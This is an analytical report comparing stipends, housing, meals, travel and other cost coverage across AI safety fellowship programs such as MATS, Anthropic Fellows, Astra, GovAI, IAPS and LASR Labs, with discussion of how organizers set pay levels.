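# Stipends and cost coverage in AI safety training programs

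## What the programs are and what they pay

AI safety training programs prepare people to work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, through technical research or policy. Most last from one to five months. Most programs call their participants fellows. A fellow usually carries out a project under an experienced mentor and attends seminars and social events with their cohort, the group that starts on the same date. Few programs require a doctorate or previous work in the field. Past participants at LASR Labs, a London program, include undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and chemists and physicists who had never worked on AI safety.

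In *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, Larkin (2026) calls MATS (now short for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) the largest and best-known technical program. Its next cohort is a fair example of a full-time fellowship. From January 19 to April 10, 2027, fellows in Berkeley and London will work 40 hours a week on their own research projects, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and unblocking stalled projects. Fellows normally submit a research plan midway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. Those with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can stay for another 6 or 12 months, and about 80% of fellows who apply for this extension receive it.

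Other programs follow the same outline but involve different work. LASR Labs puts fellows in teams of three or four, gives them a week to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing, and then gives each team twelve weeks to write and submit one paper. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, trains people for policy work. In its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, up to 45 fellows will spend two weeks together in Washington and then ten weeks on projects such as briefings, workshops or comments on draft legislation. GovAI, another think tank, has a London track for people who don't want to do research. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers projects in areas like events, outreach and program management. ARENA, also in London, is closer to a course. Larkin describes it as a four-to-five-week bootcamp that teaches engineers the skills the research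 programs look for.

Larkin cites a May 2026 guide on the forum LessWrong that put acceptance rates at 3–10% for the selective full-time programs and near 20% for part-time remote ones. The guide's figure for Anthropic's fellowship was about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications.

Nonprofits, including MATS and GovAI, run most of these programs and depend mainly on philanthropic grants. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has long been the field's largest grantmaker. AI companies also run and pay for fellowships. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Its fellows choose from project ideas their mentors pitch and work for four months. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027.

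The two kinds of organizer overlap. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the Astra program. It also provides workspace for OpenAI's fellows, and it handled applications and interviews for Anthropic's May and July 2026 cohorts. An applicant might therefore deal with the same staff about two or three programs with very different pay.

### Stipend, in-kind coverage and compute

A stipend is a fixed sum that a program pays a fellow to live on. It is usually a grant rather than a wage. MATS tells its fellows to regard the money as a private grant for independent research and for taking part in an educational seminar program, and warns that they may owe tax on it under the rules of their country of residence. Terms vary even within one organization. GovAI calls the money a salary in London, but mostly calls it a stipend for the *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, which runs on the same dates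 in Washington.

In-kind coverage means costs a program pays directly, such as housing, meals, travel and office space. The stipend and in-kind coverage together make up the pay package.

A compute budget is money for running AI models in research, such as by renting processors or buying access to a company's models. Fellows can't spend it on living expenses, so it doesn't count as pay here. Compute budgets are large, and organizers advertise them right next to the stipend. MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus compute of up to $8,000 a month for non-technical projects and up to $16,000 for technical ones. The total for a technical fellow can reach $22,400 a month, of which less than a third is pay. Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000 a month for compute, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* offers up to the same amount. A big compute budget can still be a good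 reason to choose a program, since it determines which experiments a fellow can afford to run.

### Current packages

The table below gives the standard terms for the latest cohort of each program whose organizer publishes an amount. It includes one more Cambridge program, ERA, which takes both researchers and entrepreneurs. The weekly rate is the total divided by the number of weeks, except for Astra, where it is twelve monthly payments divided by 52. Dollar equivalents of British stipends are approximate and assume $1.34 to the pound. "None listed" means the organizer does not mention the item in its terms.

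The $4,615 a week in Anthropic's row comes from a job board's copy of the posting for the Economics and Policy workstream of its January 2027 cohort. For the safety research cohort that starts the same month, Anthropic refers applicants to the job description for the stipend. The last safety posting on Anthropic's own site, for the May and July 2026 cohorts, listed $3,850 a week. The new rate probably applies to all January 2027 fellows, but this is an inference.

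| Program and cohort | Published stipend | Weekly rate, full-time | Housing | Meals | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, January 2027 (US, UK or Canada) | $4,615 a week for 4 months | $4,615 | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Astra, September 2026 to February 2027 (Berkeley), run by Constellation | $8,400 a month | About $1,940 | None listed | Shared meals | None listed |
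| GovAI, Winter 2027 (Washington) | $21,000 for 12 weeks | $1,750 | None listed | Weekday lunch | Support for the trip to Washington |
| IAPS, Spring 2027 (Washington or London) | $21,000 for 12 weeks; $27,000 for senior fellows | $1,750; $2,250 senior | Opening two weeks only | Daily lunch in the Washington office | For the opening two weeks |
| MATS, Winter 2027 (Berkeley or London) | $19,200 for 12 weeks | $1,600 | Yes | Weekday lunch and dinner | To and from the program |
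| LASR Labs, Winter 2027 (London) | £15,000 for 13 weeks | About £1,154 ($1,550) | None listed | Food | Flights |
| IAPS, Spring 2027 (remote) | $18,000 for 12 weeks; $24,000 for senior fellows | $1,500; $2,000 senior | Opening two weeks only | None listed | For the opening two weeks |
| ERA, Winter 2027 (Cambridge, UK) | £10,000 for 10 weeks | £1,000 ($1,340) | None listed | During working hours | Travel expenses |
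| GovAI, Winter 2027 (London) | £12,000 for 12 weeks | £1,000 ($1,340) | None listed | Weekday lunch | Support for the trip to London |

Anthropic pays far more than the other programs. Its rate is about 2.4 times Astra's, and even its older rate of $3,850 would be almost exactly twice Astra's. The other programs pay fairly similar amounts, with ordinary rates from about $1,340 to $1,940 a week and somewhat higher rates for senior policy fellows at IAPS. MATS pays a cash stipend near the middle, and it is the only program in the table that houses its fellows throughout.

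OpenAI is absent because its announcement mentions a monthly stipend without giving the amount, and refers applicants to the application form for details. ARENA is absent because Larkin lists travel, visa expenses, accommodation and meals as covered in its most recent run, in October and November 2026, but no stipend. On those terms, a participant would have few expenses during the five weeks in London but also no income, which would be harder for someone with rent to pay at home.

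Organizers sometimes make exceptions to their standard terms. GovAI invites candidates for its Washington fellowship to get in touch if the pay would prevent them from taking part, and says it may be able to accommodate them. IAPS adds healthcare benefits and $500 for professional development to the stipend, and in some cases gives fellows more money to help them change careers.

### Why the headline figures are hard to compare

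Even something as simple as the length of a month causes trouble. The $6,400 a month that MATS advertises is four times the weekly $1,600, so its "month" is 28 days long. A calendar month averages about 4.33 weeks, which makes the stipend roughly $6,930 per calendar month. Astra's $8,400 presumably refers to calendar months. Anyone who puts the two advertised figures side by side will conclude that Astra pays 31% more than MATS. By the week, the difference is 21%. (This is an unusual case of an advertisement making an offer look worse than it is.)

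The same ambiguity makes a larger difference in the extension phase, for which MATS offers $7,680 a month. Over a full year, that comes to $92,160 if a month means a calendar month and $99,840 if it means four weeks. A fellow deciding whether to turn down a job would want to know which total applies. The simplest fix is to publish a weekly rate and the total for the whole program, as MATS does for its main program in its answers to applicants.

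Housing affects the ranking more than how months are counted. Astra pays about $340 a week more than MATS, or about $1,470 per calendar month, but its fellows have to find and pay for their own housing in Berkeley. A fellow whose rent would be more than $1,470 a month is better off with MATS, which covers housing, even before counting the weekday dinners and travel it also covers. MATS compares even more favorably with GovAI in Washington, which pays only $650 a month more, because it would be hard to rent a room there for that amount. At the January rate, an Anthropic fellow receives about $13,000 a month more than a MATS fellow, which exceeds any plausible rent.

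These sums are for a fellow who has to move. Someone who already lives in Berkeley with a partner and a lease gets little or nothing from a free room, and so is better off with the larger stipend. A fellow who keeps paying for an apartment at home during the program also benefits from the larger stipend, but needs the free room as well. How much housing is worth in cash, and to whom, is a separate question for organizers.

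Totals can mislead as much as monthly figures do. GovAI in London and ERA in Cambridge both pay £1,000 a week, but GovAI's total is £12,000 and ERA's is £10,000 because GovAI's program is two weeks longer. LASR Labs pays £15,000, which is about 15% more per week. For a fellow who has to leave a job to take part, the length of the program may matter more than the rate. Anthropic pays about $80,000 over four months at its January rate, Astra pays $42,000 over five months, and MATS pays $19,200 over twelve weeks, after which the fellow needs an extension, a grant or a job.

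Part-time fellowships are even harder to compare. MATS, GovAI in Washington and IAPS are normally full-time and scale down the stipend for part-time fellows, so their pay converts easily to a full-time rate. MATS reduces it in proportion to hours, so a fellow with permission to work 20 hours a week would receive $800. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organization, pays fellows $5,000 for its part-time *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, which runs from September 30, 2026 to February 28, 2027. That is about $230 a week, far less than anything in the table. But fellows can presumably keep another job, and the full-time equivalent can't be calculated without a figure for weekly hours.

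Stipends also depend on location. For mid-2026, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in Britain and C$4,300 in Canada. The January posting lists $4,615, £3,440 and C$6,470, which implies exchange rates of about $1.34 to the pound and C$1.40 to the dollar. At those rates, the British and Canadian fellows of 2026 got roughly 20% less than their American colleagues. The January figures remove that difference, so the stipend rose by a fifth in dollars and by about half in the other two currencies.

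IAPS does something closer to the reverse. It quotes one dollar amount for remote fellows, whom it can employ in many countries, and adds $3,000, or $250 a week, for those who work in Washington or London. A remote fellow in a cheap city could easily have more left after living costs on $1,500 a week than a colleague in Washington has on $1,750.

Work and visa rules limit which programs an applicant can join. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and must stay in that country during the program. GovAI's Washington fellowship and the Washington track at IAPS also require the right to work in the United States. MATS and Constellation can both support a J-1, the American visa for exchange visitors. In Britain, LASR Labs, ERA and GovAI all help with visas, but MATS gives no visa support for its London office.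 An applicant from India or Brazil without the right to work in any of these countries is therefore ineligible for the program in the top row of the table. The best-paid remaining options are Astra, at about $1,940 a week, and, for senior policy people, remote work for IAPS at $2,000 a week.

Secondhand figures are another source of error. Larkin's directory, dated November 4, 2026, lists the MATS stipend as $1,250 a week, but MATS itself gives $1,600 for Winter 2027. The lower figure may come from an earlier cohort. An applicant who relied on it would underestimate the stipend by $4,200 over twelve weeks. Larkin also reports that MATS provides housing in Berkeley but a housing stipend in London. MATS's own summary of what fellows receive doesn't make this distinction, so anyone planning to spend the winter in London may want to ask MATS about it.

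### The top rates beside other short research jobs

The weekly rate of $4,615 and the older rate of $3,850 appear to be annual salaries of $240,000 and about $200,000 divided by 52. By the same conversion, Astra's stipend is equivalent to $100,800 a year and MATS's to $83,200 plus housing.

AI companies and nonprofits also pay more experienced people to do fixed-term research, and those rates offer a comparison for fellowship pay. Anthropic is recruiting professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers who want to move into AI safety for a residency of six weeks to six months, which pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. That role is for people in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law who have a doctorate, are finishing one, or have equivalent research experience.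 Anthropic's ordinary fellowship, which is open to newcomers to the field without a doctorate or published paper, pays about $80,000 over four months, or four-fifths of the minimum for the Conceptual Reasoning Fellow.

The gap between the two levels is wider on the nonprofit side. MATS has a residency for independent researchers that lasts 6 to 24 months. Larkin reports that it pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, plus benefits and up to $25,000 for relocation. Annualized, the MATS fellowship stipend is a little over half the minimum residency pay. An Anthropic fellow's rate would fall about two-thirds of the way up the residency's pay range.

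The most likely explanation is that the two stipends serve different purposes. LASR Labs describes its £15,000 as money for living expenses in London, and most stipends in the table are likewise enough to live on for a few months. Anthropic's fellowship is partly a way to hire people. Its posting for the 2026 cohorts asked for people interested in a full-time role at the company, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined it full-time. A company that hopes to hire about a third of its fellows has more reason to pay them something near a salary than a nonprofit that mostly prepares people for jobs elsewhere does.

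## Choosing the stipend level

An organizer who doesn't plan to hire the fellows has no salary scale to start from. They can set the stipend in four main ways: ask past fellows for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, match similar programs, cover local living costs, or approach what fellows could earn in industry. For a full-time program in Berkeley, these methods give figures from about $540 a week plus housing, the average minimum that MATS alumni gave in 2023, to the $4,615 a week that Anthropic pays without housing.

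### Asking past fellows for their minimum

The best-documented example is a pay cut at MATS, whose eight-week program in summer 2023 came with a stipend of $40 an hour. Another nonprofit, AI Safety Support, provided the stipends as grants, while MATS paid for housing, office space and travel. MATS surveyed its alumni afterward and learned that many would have come for less. It published the results in its retrospective on the following winter's program.

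The lowest stipend for which alumni would still have taken part averaged $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour. That average includes the 35% who would have come for free. Among the rest, the average was $3,486 a month, or $21.79 an hour. MATS again counted four weeks to a month, so the $40 hourly rate came to $6,400 a month.

(The two averages don't quite fit together. If 35% answered zero and the others averaged $3,486, the overall average should be about $2,270. A zero share of 38% would fit. The discrepancy is too small to affect the decision.)

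MATS and AI Safety Support set the stipend at $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, for winter 2023–24. MATS said this rate would have satisfied 85% of alumni, was more than double the average minimum, and was still higher than what comparable academic mentorship programs offered. It also left money for about 18 more fellows.

The 85% is the most useful of these figures, because an average minimum gives little indication of how many people a program would lose at a given stipend. If 85% would have accepted $30 an hour, 15% would have turned it down, which would be nine people in a cohort of 60. Those who would have refused make up 23% of the alumni who needed any stipend.

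The answers also don't point to a level above which money stops mattering. Between nothing and $4,800 a month, the share of alumni willing to come rises from 35% to 85%, or about 10 percentage points per $1,000. Between $4,800 and the old $6,400, it rises by the remaining 15 points, or about 9 per $1,000. (This assumes that everyone in the survey would have accepted $6,400.)

MATS concluded that it could make the cut without jeopardizing the talent of its applicant pool, which assumes that the 15% were replaceable. They may have been, since MATS considered even the applicants it narrowly rejected quite talented. But MATS also believes that most of its impact comes from the most promising applicants. If those people tend to have higher minimums, losing 15% of a cohort could remove far more than 15% of its value. The retrospective doesn't compare alumni's minimums with how well they did. MATS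 asks mentors to rate their fellows, so an organizer with similar records could make this comparison fairly easily.

MATS asked some alumni who had given low figures to explain them. Some had savings, other funding or a job to return to. Others mentioned the housing, food and office space MATS already provided, or had expected to earn little while they moved into AI safety. One would have come without a stipend, but took the money as evidence that MATS was "a serious programme that expects to get serious people".

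These reasons limit how far other organizers can use the numbers. A program without free housing would need to add rent to all of them. Someone who expected low pay in 2023 also might not expect it now that Anthropic pays newcomers $4,615 a week. The comment about seriousness is a reason to pay people more than their minimum, but it is one person's comment, and an organizer can't work out from it how large a stipend has to be to look serious.

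#### Hindsight and survivorship

MATS acknowledged two weaknesses in the survey. First, alumni know how valuable the program turned out to be for them, which someone deciding whether to apply can't know. Alumni whose fellowship led to a career in the field may sincerely believe that they would have done it for free, although they might have hesitated at the time. Second, alumni have already been paid, so they lose no money by naming a low figure. Both effects probably lower the reported minimums.

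The other weakness is survivorship bias. An alumni survey covers only people who took part, so it leaves out anyone for whom the stipend was too low. For example, if 100 suitable candidates have minimum acceptable stipends spread evenly from nothing to $10,000 a month, a program that pays $6,400 will attract 64 of them, and their average minimum will be $3,200. If the organizer then cuts the stipend to $3,200, the program will attract only 32, and the next survey will give an average of $1,600, which will seem to justify another cut.

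MATS pointed out that these caveats would apply at any stipend level. That is true, but survivorship bias matters more for some decisions than for others. Past fellows are the right people to ask when estimating how many fellows the cut from $40 to $30 an hour would lose, because anyone left out for finding $40 too little would also have refused $30. But their answers can't show whether $40 was already too low, or whether $50 would have brought in stronger applicants.

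An organizer can find that out only by asking people who declined an offer, or who considered the program and never applied. MATS had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher, and expected to lose some applicants this way even at the best possible rate. Applicants are easier to reach than people who never applied, but they may name a low figure if they suspect that their answer affects their chances of admission.

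#### A conflict between two MATS reports

In a later report on its alumni's careers, MATS said that 30% of respondents were willing to come without a stipend. The 72 respondents, who answered in early to mid 2024, were 46% of the alumni from the first four programs. The difference from 35% is small (about four of 72 people), and the two surveys may not have reached the same people.

The reports also disagree about what fellows received. The alumni report gives the summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, but the retrospective gives $40 an hour, which is $6,400 a month. The retrospective is more likely to be right. It lists the reduction from $40 to $30 an hour among the main changes after the summer program and uses it to calculate the number of extra places. The alumni report's $4,800 matches the $30 rate paid the following winter.

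Even an accurate minimum is only the lowest stipend a person would accept. A fellow on that amount might have to take side work or spend their savings, but a full-time program is meant to let them concentrate on research. A survey of minimums therefore works better as a check on a proposed stipend than as a way to choose one.

### Matching other programs

According to MATS, Constellation adopted the $30 rate for the programs it ran in Berkeley that same winter, the Astra fellowship and a program for visiting researchers. These programs competed with MATS for some of the same people. One MATS fellow said they would have joined Astra that winter without MATS.

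When programs pay the same, applicants can choose between them by mentor and project. Matching other programs' stipends also keeps nonprofits from bidding against each other with money from the same few donors. It takes almost no work, since most programs publish their rates.

An organizer who copies another program's rate also copies any mistake in it. The $30 rate was based largely on survey answers from people whose housing was free, so it is a much worse offer for fellows who pay their own rent. If several programs copy one another, their rates will look like a consensus even though they all come from a single survey. It is better to match the whole pay package, including the cash value of housing and meals.

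An organizer also has to decide which programs to match. MATS compared itself with academic mentorship programs, without naming them. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Fellowship and Benefits for Research Fellows* gives an idea of academic rates. Its predoctoral fellows received a living stipend of $54,600 a year in 2024–25, or $1,050 a week, plus health insurance and tuition for up to one class a quarter. The $30 rate was 14% higher, at $1,200 a week, and came with housing.

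An organizer who matches Anthropic instead of Stanford would pay fellows more than four times as much. The right comparison depends on where the fellows would otherwise go.

### Covering local living costs

The usual justification for stipends is that some promising people couldn't afford to take part without them. If that is the purpose, the natural amount is the cost of living near the office for the length of the program. Donors will find this figure easy to understand, and organizers can defend it without estimating what fellows are worth.

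Stipends meant to cover living costs can differ widely, even within one program. LASR Labs offered £11,000 for living expenses in London for the 13 weeks from July to October 2026. For the 13 weeks from January to April 2027, it offers £15,000, described in almost the same words. Both offers include food, office space and travel. London's living costs did not rise by 36% in six months, so at least one of the stipends can't be a close estimate of them, and either the summer fellows had to budget carefully or the winter fellows can save some of the money.

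The size of the stipend depends on the fellow's circumstances and on which expenses the organizer decides to cover. Suppose a fellow needs £2,000 a month for rent and other expenses in London, still pays £600 a month for a room at home, and owes 20% tax on the stipend. They need £2,600 a month after tax, which is £3,250 before tax, or £9,750 for three months. If the organizer adds a month of expenses for the job search afterward, the total is £13,000. If the fellow has nothing to pay at home, three months cost £7,500.

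A stipend that ends on the program's last day leaves fellows without support in the month afterward, when they may still be waiting for a grant decision. In winter 2023–24, MATS found that funding became a bigger obstacle to fellows' careers over the course of the program. By the end, only a lack of publications worried more of them. To continue their projects, 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, and 30 received grants. MATS now arranges the funding for its extension itself. In MATS's later alumni survey, one respondent said that working on short-term grants was too stressful.

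Living costs are still a good floor for the stipend, because fellows who are paid less must rely on savings or family. Basing the stipend on living costs works less well for attracting people who already have jobs, because it ignores what they would give up.

### Approaching industry pay

Supporters of higher stipends argue that people with strong machine learning skills can earn a lot in industry, so a program that offers far less will struggle to recruit them, however good its mentors are. One supporter put entry-level data science pay in the United States at around $8,000 a month.

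That is roughly $1,850 a week, which some nonprofits already match. Astra pays about $1,940, and MATS pays $1,600 plus housing. These stipends are close to what a recent graduate could earn in industry, but far below the pay of an experienced engineer or of anyone at a leading AI company.

When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would most likely have done without the program, about 21% said they would have worked at a tech company on something other than alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Another 24% would have done alignment research on their own, 13% would have done it with a mentor, and 13% would have taken classes. Almost half of the cohort were students. So for at least half, the opportunity cost was well below an engineer's salary.

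But survivorship bias affects these numbers too, because the people in that cohort had all accepted $30 an hour. Engineers who wouldn't leave a job for that amount weren't asked, and they are the people supporters of high stipends want to attract by paying more.

When Anthropic launched its fellowship in late 2024, it aimed mainly to help mid-career technical professionals move into AI safety, though the program was open to others. Anthropic also recruits from the program, and by early 2026 it had made full-time offers to over 40% of the fellows in earlier cohorts.

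Some people think even modest stipends are too high. One critic argued in an online discussion that $3,000 a month is far too much for beginners in fellowships in London and Switzerland. The critic described these fellows as people with barely a bachelor's degree and no work experience, whose research might well achieve nothing. The critic also rejected comparisons with researchers at Anthropic, because fellows aren't yet that kind of researcher, and said the field is too quick to assume that machine learning engineers deserve exceptional pay.

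Others replied that $3,000 a month (about $17 an hour at 40 hours a week) is less than the minimum wage in San Francisco or Geneva and close to the voluntary "living wage" in London. I think they are right about the amount. Beginners pay the same rent as anyone else, even if their research may be worth very little, and $3,000 covers little beyond rent and food in those cities.

The objection is stronger against the top of the range. Anthropic's January rate is about $20,000 a month, nearly seven times the amount the critic had in mind, and beginners can get it too. A nonprofit that paid this much to a student who would have come for $1,200 a week would gain little from the extra money. But an engineer with a mortgage and a job offer might not come for less. The argument for near-industry pay therefore applies to experienced people, and only weakly to a cohort that is half students.

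### How rates have changed since 2023

Three organizers have published enough figures to track their stipend rates over time. The oldest figure for LASR Labs comes from an October 2024 announcement, Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*.

| Program and cohort | Published stipend | Weekly rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2023 | $40 an hour | $1,600 |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | $30 an hour | $1,200 |
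| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | $1,250 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $1,600 a week | $1,600 |
| LASR Labs, as advertised in October 2024 | £11,000 for 13 weeks | £846 |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | £11,000 for 13 weeks | £846 |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | £15,000 for 13 weeks | £1,154 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $2,100 a week | $2,100 |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | $3,850 a week | $3,850 |
| Anthropic, January 2027 (Economics and Policy posting) | $4,615 a week | $4,615 |

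The weekly rate of $1,250 for MATS in autumn 2026 is based on a four-week month, like its other figures. Larkin's directory also lists $1,250, so that entry is probably the autumn rate, not an error.

MATS paid almost the same in autumn 2026 as in winter 2023–24, then raised its rate by 28% for the next cohort. The new rate is again $40 an hour, which buys less than it did in summer 2023. Assuming inflation of 3% a year, a fellow would need about $44 an hour in early 2027 to have the same purchasing power. LASR Labs kept its stipend at £11,000 from late 2024 to summer 2026, so the stipend's real value also fell before it rose to £15,000.

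Anthropic's weekly stipend has more than doubled in under two years, but the total per fellow has grown less because the program went from six months to four. Six months at $2,100 a week came to about $54,600, while four months at the January rate come to about $80,000, or 47% more. Stanford paid its predoctoral fellows about $54,600 for a whole year.

None of the three organizers explains in its terms for applicants why it made the increases. In 2024, Anthropic said it wanted a fellowship because the field needed more researchers and many talented people were unsure how to enter it, but it didn't explain how it had set the stipend. MATS explained its cut in detail but gave no reason for returning to $40, so the return isn't evidence of whether the cut was a mistake.

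### Paying different fellows different amounts

#### By country

An organizer with fellows in several countries can pay everyone the same amount or adjust stipends for local prices or local salaries. Anthropic's British and Canadian rates for mid-2026 were worth about 20% less than its American rate, a difference of about $13,000 over four months for the same kind of work. Its January 2027 rates are roughly equal across countries.

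Currency movements don't explain the gap. The three stipends would have been equal only with the pound at $1.67 and the US dollar at C$1.12, far from current exchange rates. Tech salaries are generally lower in Britain and Canada, so a company that bases stipends on local industry pay might well choose these figures. An organizer who starts from living costs would have more trouble justifying them, since London is expensive.

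Anthropic's January posting also lists a rate in euros, €4,110, although the program doesn't accept fellows based in the euro area. Anthropic's residency for senior people likewise pays about the same in Britain and the United States. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a job board's summary of the British posting, lists a range of £265,000 to £375,000 a year, or about $355,000 to $503,000. The American range is $350,000 to $500,000.

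MATS lists the same stipend, $1,600 a week, for Berkeley and London. A single rate is easier to defend for MATS than for most programs because MATS handles housing separately, and rent is usually the largest difference in cost between cities. GovAI's London fellows, who pay their own rent, receive about 23% less than its Washington fellows.

A single dollar rate exposes fellows outside the US to exchange-rate changes. If MATS pays its London fellows in dollars, they get about £1,190 a week now, and would get about £110 less if the pound rose by a tenth against the dollar. Fellows on a 12-week stipend can't easily make up the difference. An organizer can avoid the problem by fixing the amount in local currency when it makes the offer.

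#### By experience

Pivotal, a London research program, offered separate places to fellows and senior fellows in its nine-week cohort of early 2026. It advertised stipends of £6,000 to £8,000, or about £670 to £890 a week, plus meals and accommodation support. If fellows received the bottom of that range and senior fellows the top, senior fellows received a third more. IAPS pays its senior policy fellows 29% more in Washington and London, and 33% more if they work remotely.

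Anthropic pays everyone in its ordinary fellowship the same rate and runs separate programs for more experienced people. Its residency offers "compensation that reflects seniority", and the bottom of the residency's pay range is 46% above the annualized January rate for fellows. This gap is larger than at Pivotal or IAPS, but the difference in experience is also larger.

Paying experienced people more gets some of the benefits of near-industry pay without the cost of raising everyone's stipend. But experience is only a rough guide to how much income someone would give up. A chemist with a doctorate may earn less than a programmer who never finished college. The MATS survey could have helped, but the retrospective doesn't break down the minimums by career stage.

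MATS pays all fellows at the same rate, though their educational backgrounds vary widely. Its winter 2023–24 cohort included fellows with no college education, while about 28% had a doctorate or were working on one. A uniform rate spares the organizer from grading people and fellows from comparing themselves with each other. It probably also means that some students receive more than they need and some experienced engineers never apply.

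#### By hours

MATS reduces its stipend proportionally for missed weeks as well as for shorter hours, so everyone gets the same $40 for an hour of research. Someone who joined for eight weeks at 30 hours a week would receive $9,600, half of the full $19,200.

Prorating the stipend for part-time fellows is fair if it replaces earnings, because they can earn money elsewhere. It works less well if the stipend is meant to cover living costs, which don't fall by half when someone's hours do. A fellow who spends the other 20 hours on a paid job will be fine on $800 a week, but one who spends them looking after a child or a sick parent has no second income and may have higher expenses.

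Anthropic avoids the calculation by expecting all fellows to work full-time. When it launched the program, it was willing to take people with other obligations, such as coursework, if they could still spend 40 hours a week on research. These fellows would get the full stipend.

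## Paying for housing, travel, meals and other costs

A stipend of $1,600 a week is worth much more to a fellow who doesn't have to pay rent from it. The three main ways organizers cover housing are to provide it themselves, as MATS does, to give fellows a fixed allowance, as Pivotal does, or to pay a stipend large enough to cover rent and let fellows find their own room, as LASR Labs does. The choice determines whether the organizer or the fellow pays the extra when rents are high, and which of them has to find the housing.

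### Rooms, allowances and larger stipends

An organizer who provides rooms takes on the risk of high rents. If rents in Berkeley were $300 a month per person above budget, a program housing 60 people for 12 weeks would have to find about $50,000 more, and the fellows would pay nothing extra. The organizer also pays for rooms left empty when someone withdraws late. Fellows are spared a difficult search, and one staff member can rent twenty rooms with much less effort than twenty fellows can rent one each. A furnished room for three months is hard to find from another country because many landlords want a longer lease and a viewing in person.

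A free room suits a single person who has to move, but it may be useless to a couple or a parent. MATS promises housing but doesn't mention partners or children. It is open to remote participation, especially for people with family obligations, though this depends mainly on the mentor. It also lets some fellows work part-time, but those who would need a J-1 visa to come to the United States can work part-time only remotely or from Britain.

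A housing allowance splits the risk of high rent between the program and the fellow. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) offered fellows from outside London £2,000 towards housing for a nine-week program, or about £960 a month. A fellow who found a room for £900 a month would have paid no rent from the stipend, while one who paid £1,200 a month would have had to add about £490 in total. Pivotal's cost stays at £2,000 however high rents go. Fellows still have to find their own rooms, but a couple can put the money towards a larger place. Fellows who already live in London get no allowance, which makes sense if the aim is to cover the extra cost of moving.

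LASR Labs fellows bear the whole risk of high living costs and keep whatever they save from the £15,000 stipend. Someone who stays with parents in London can save most of it, and a fellow with a family can rent whatever they need and can afford. The organizer has almost nothing to administer, but has to set the stipend high enough for people who rent and pay the same amount to people who don't.

Constellation has switched methods. For an earlier round of Astra, described in Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*, it provided housing and local transport, while the charity AI Safety Support gave fellows $15,000 for ten weeks of research. The more recent terms in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* are $8,400 a month with no housing listed. The cash has therefore gone up from $1,500 to about $1,940 a week, which gives fellows roughly $1,900 more a month to replace the room and transport. (The older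 grant comes to $37.50 an hour for a 40-hour week, which doesn't match the $30 that MATS reported for Astra. A 50-hour week would reconcile the two.)

Constellation still provides housing in a different program, the *Visiting Fellowship*, which is for researchers who already work full-time on AI safety. The fellowship also covers travel and weekday meals but pays no stipend. Most of these researchers presumably have a salary, so they need a place to stay in Berkeley rather than an income.

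An organizer could also let fellows choose between a room and cash, but some of the cash would go to people who would have turned down a free room anyway. If 10 of 60 fellows live nearby and don't want a room, housing them costs nothing. If the organizer offers $1,500 a month to anyone who declines a room, all ten will take it, which adds about $41,500 over twelve weeks. A smaller payment, perhaps half the value of the room, would still help a parent who can't use the room and would waste less on people with no extra rent to pay.

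Meals and travel are simpler. Nearly everyone in an office wants lunch, whatever their housing situation. Travel costs depend on where a fellow comes from, so a flat sum would overpay someone from Oxford and underpay someone from Nairobi. A cap can also be too low for people who travel far. A Cambridge research program for students limits travel claims to £300 (University of Cambridge, *What's Included*), which would pay for a train within Britain but not for most long flights. LASR Labs avoids the problem by covering the cost of flights.

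### Costs that packages often leave out

The largest of these costs is usually rent on a lease at home, which a free room near the program doesn't reduce. Subletting helps if the lease allows it. MATS, Pivotal, LASR Labs and Constellation don't list any help with this cost.

Fellows who rent near the program also need cash for a deposit before they move in, though they normally get it back.

Health insurance matters most in the United States, where people who leave a job may lose their insurance and visitors on a J-1 visa must have it. IAPS includes healthcare, and Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows access to benefits. Neither MATS nor Constellation lists insurance.

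Visa support ranges from advice to payment. MATS covers the J-1 visa for those who need one. Pivotal Research aimed to give some help and financial support, but its *Entry & Visa Information* (2024) made getting the documents "the sole responsibility of the fellows." GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers sponsorship for three-month visas but says applicants will have to stay in the country where they apply for part of the wait. That could be a problem for someone who works or studies abroad.

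Smaller gaps also add up. MATS provides lunch and dinner on weekdays, so fellows still buy 11 of their 21 meals each week, seven of them breakfasts. Grants also don't include employer pension contributions. Most people lose little from this over three months, but the loss grows for someone who moves from a fellowship to an extension and then to another grant.

None of these four organizers lists childcare as covered. Full-time care for one small child in Berkeley can cost more than $2,000 a month.

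Some programs in other fields cover more kinds of costs. The Churchill Fellowship's *FAQs for applicants* lists insurance, visas and vaccinations among the costs the fellowship funds for people who travel abroad to learn. The fellowship also normally pays for a personal assistant for fellows with disabilities. According to LSE's *Turing Scheme Funding*, Britain's Turing Scheme helps disadvantaged students on placements abroad pay for travel, passports, visas and vaccines.

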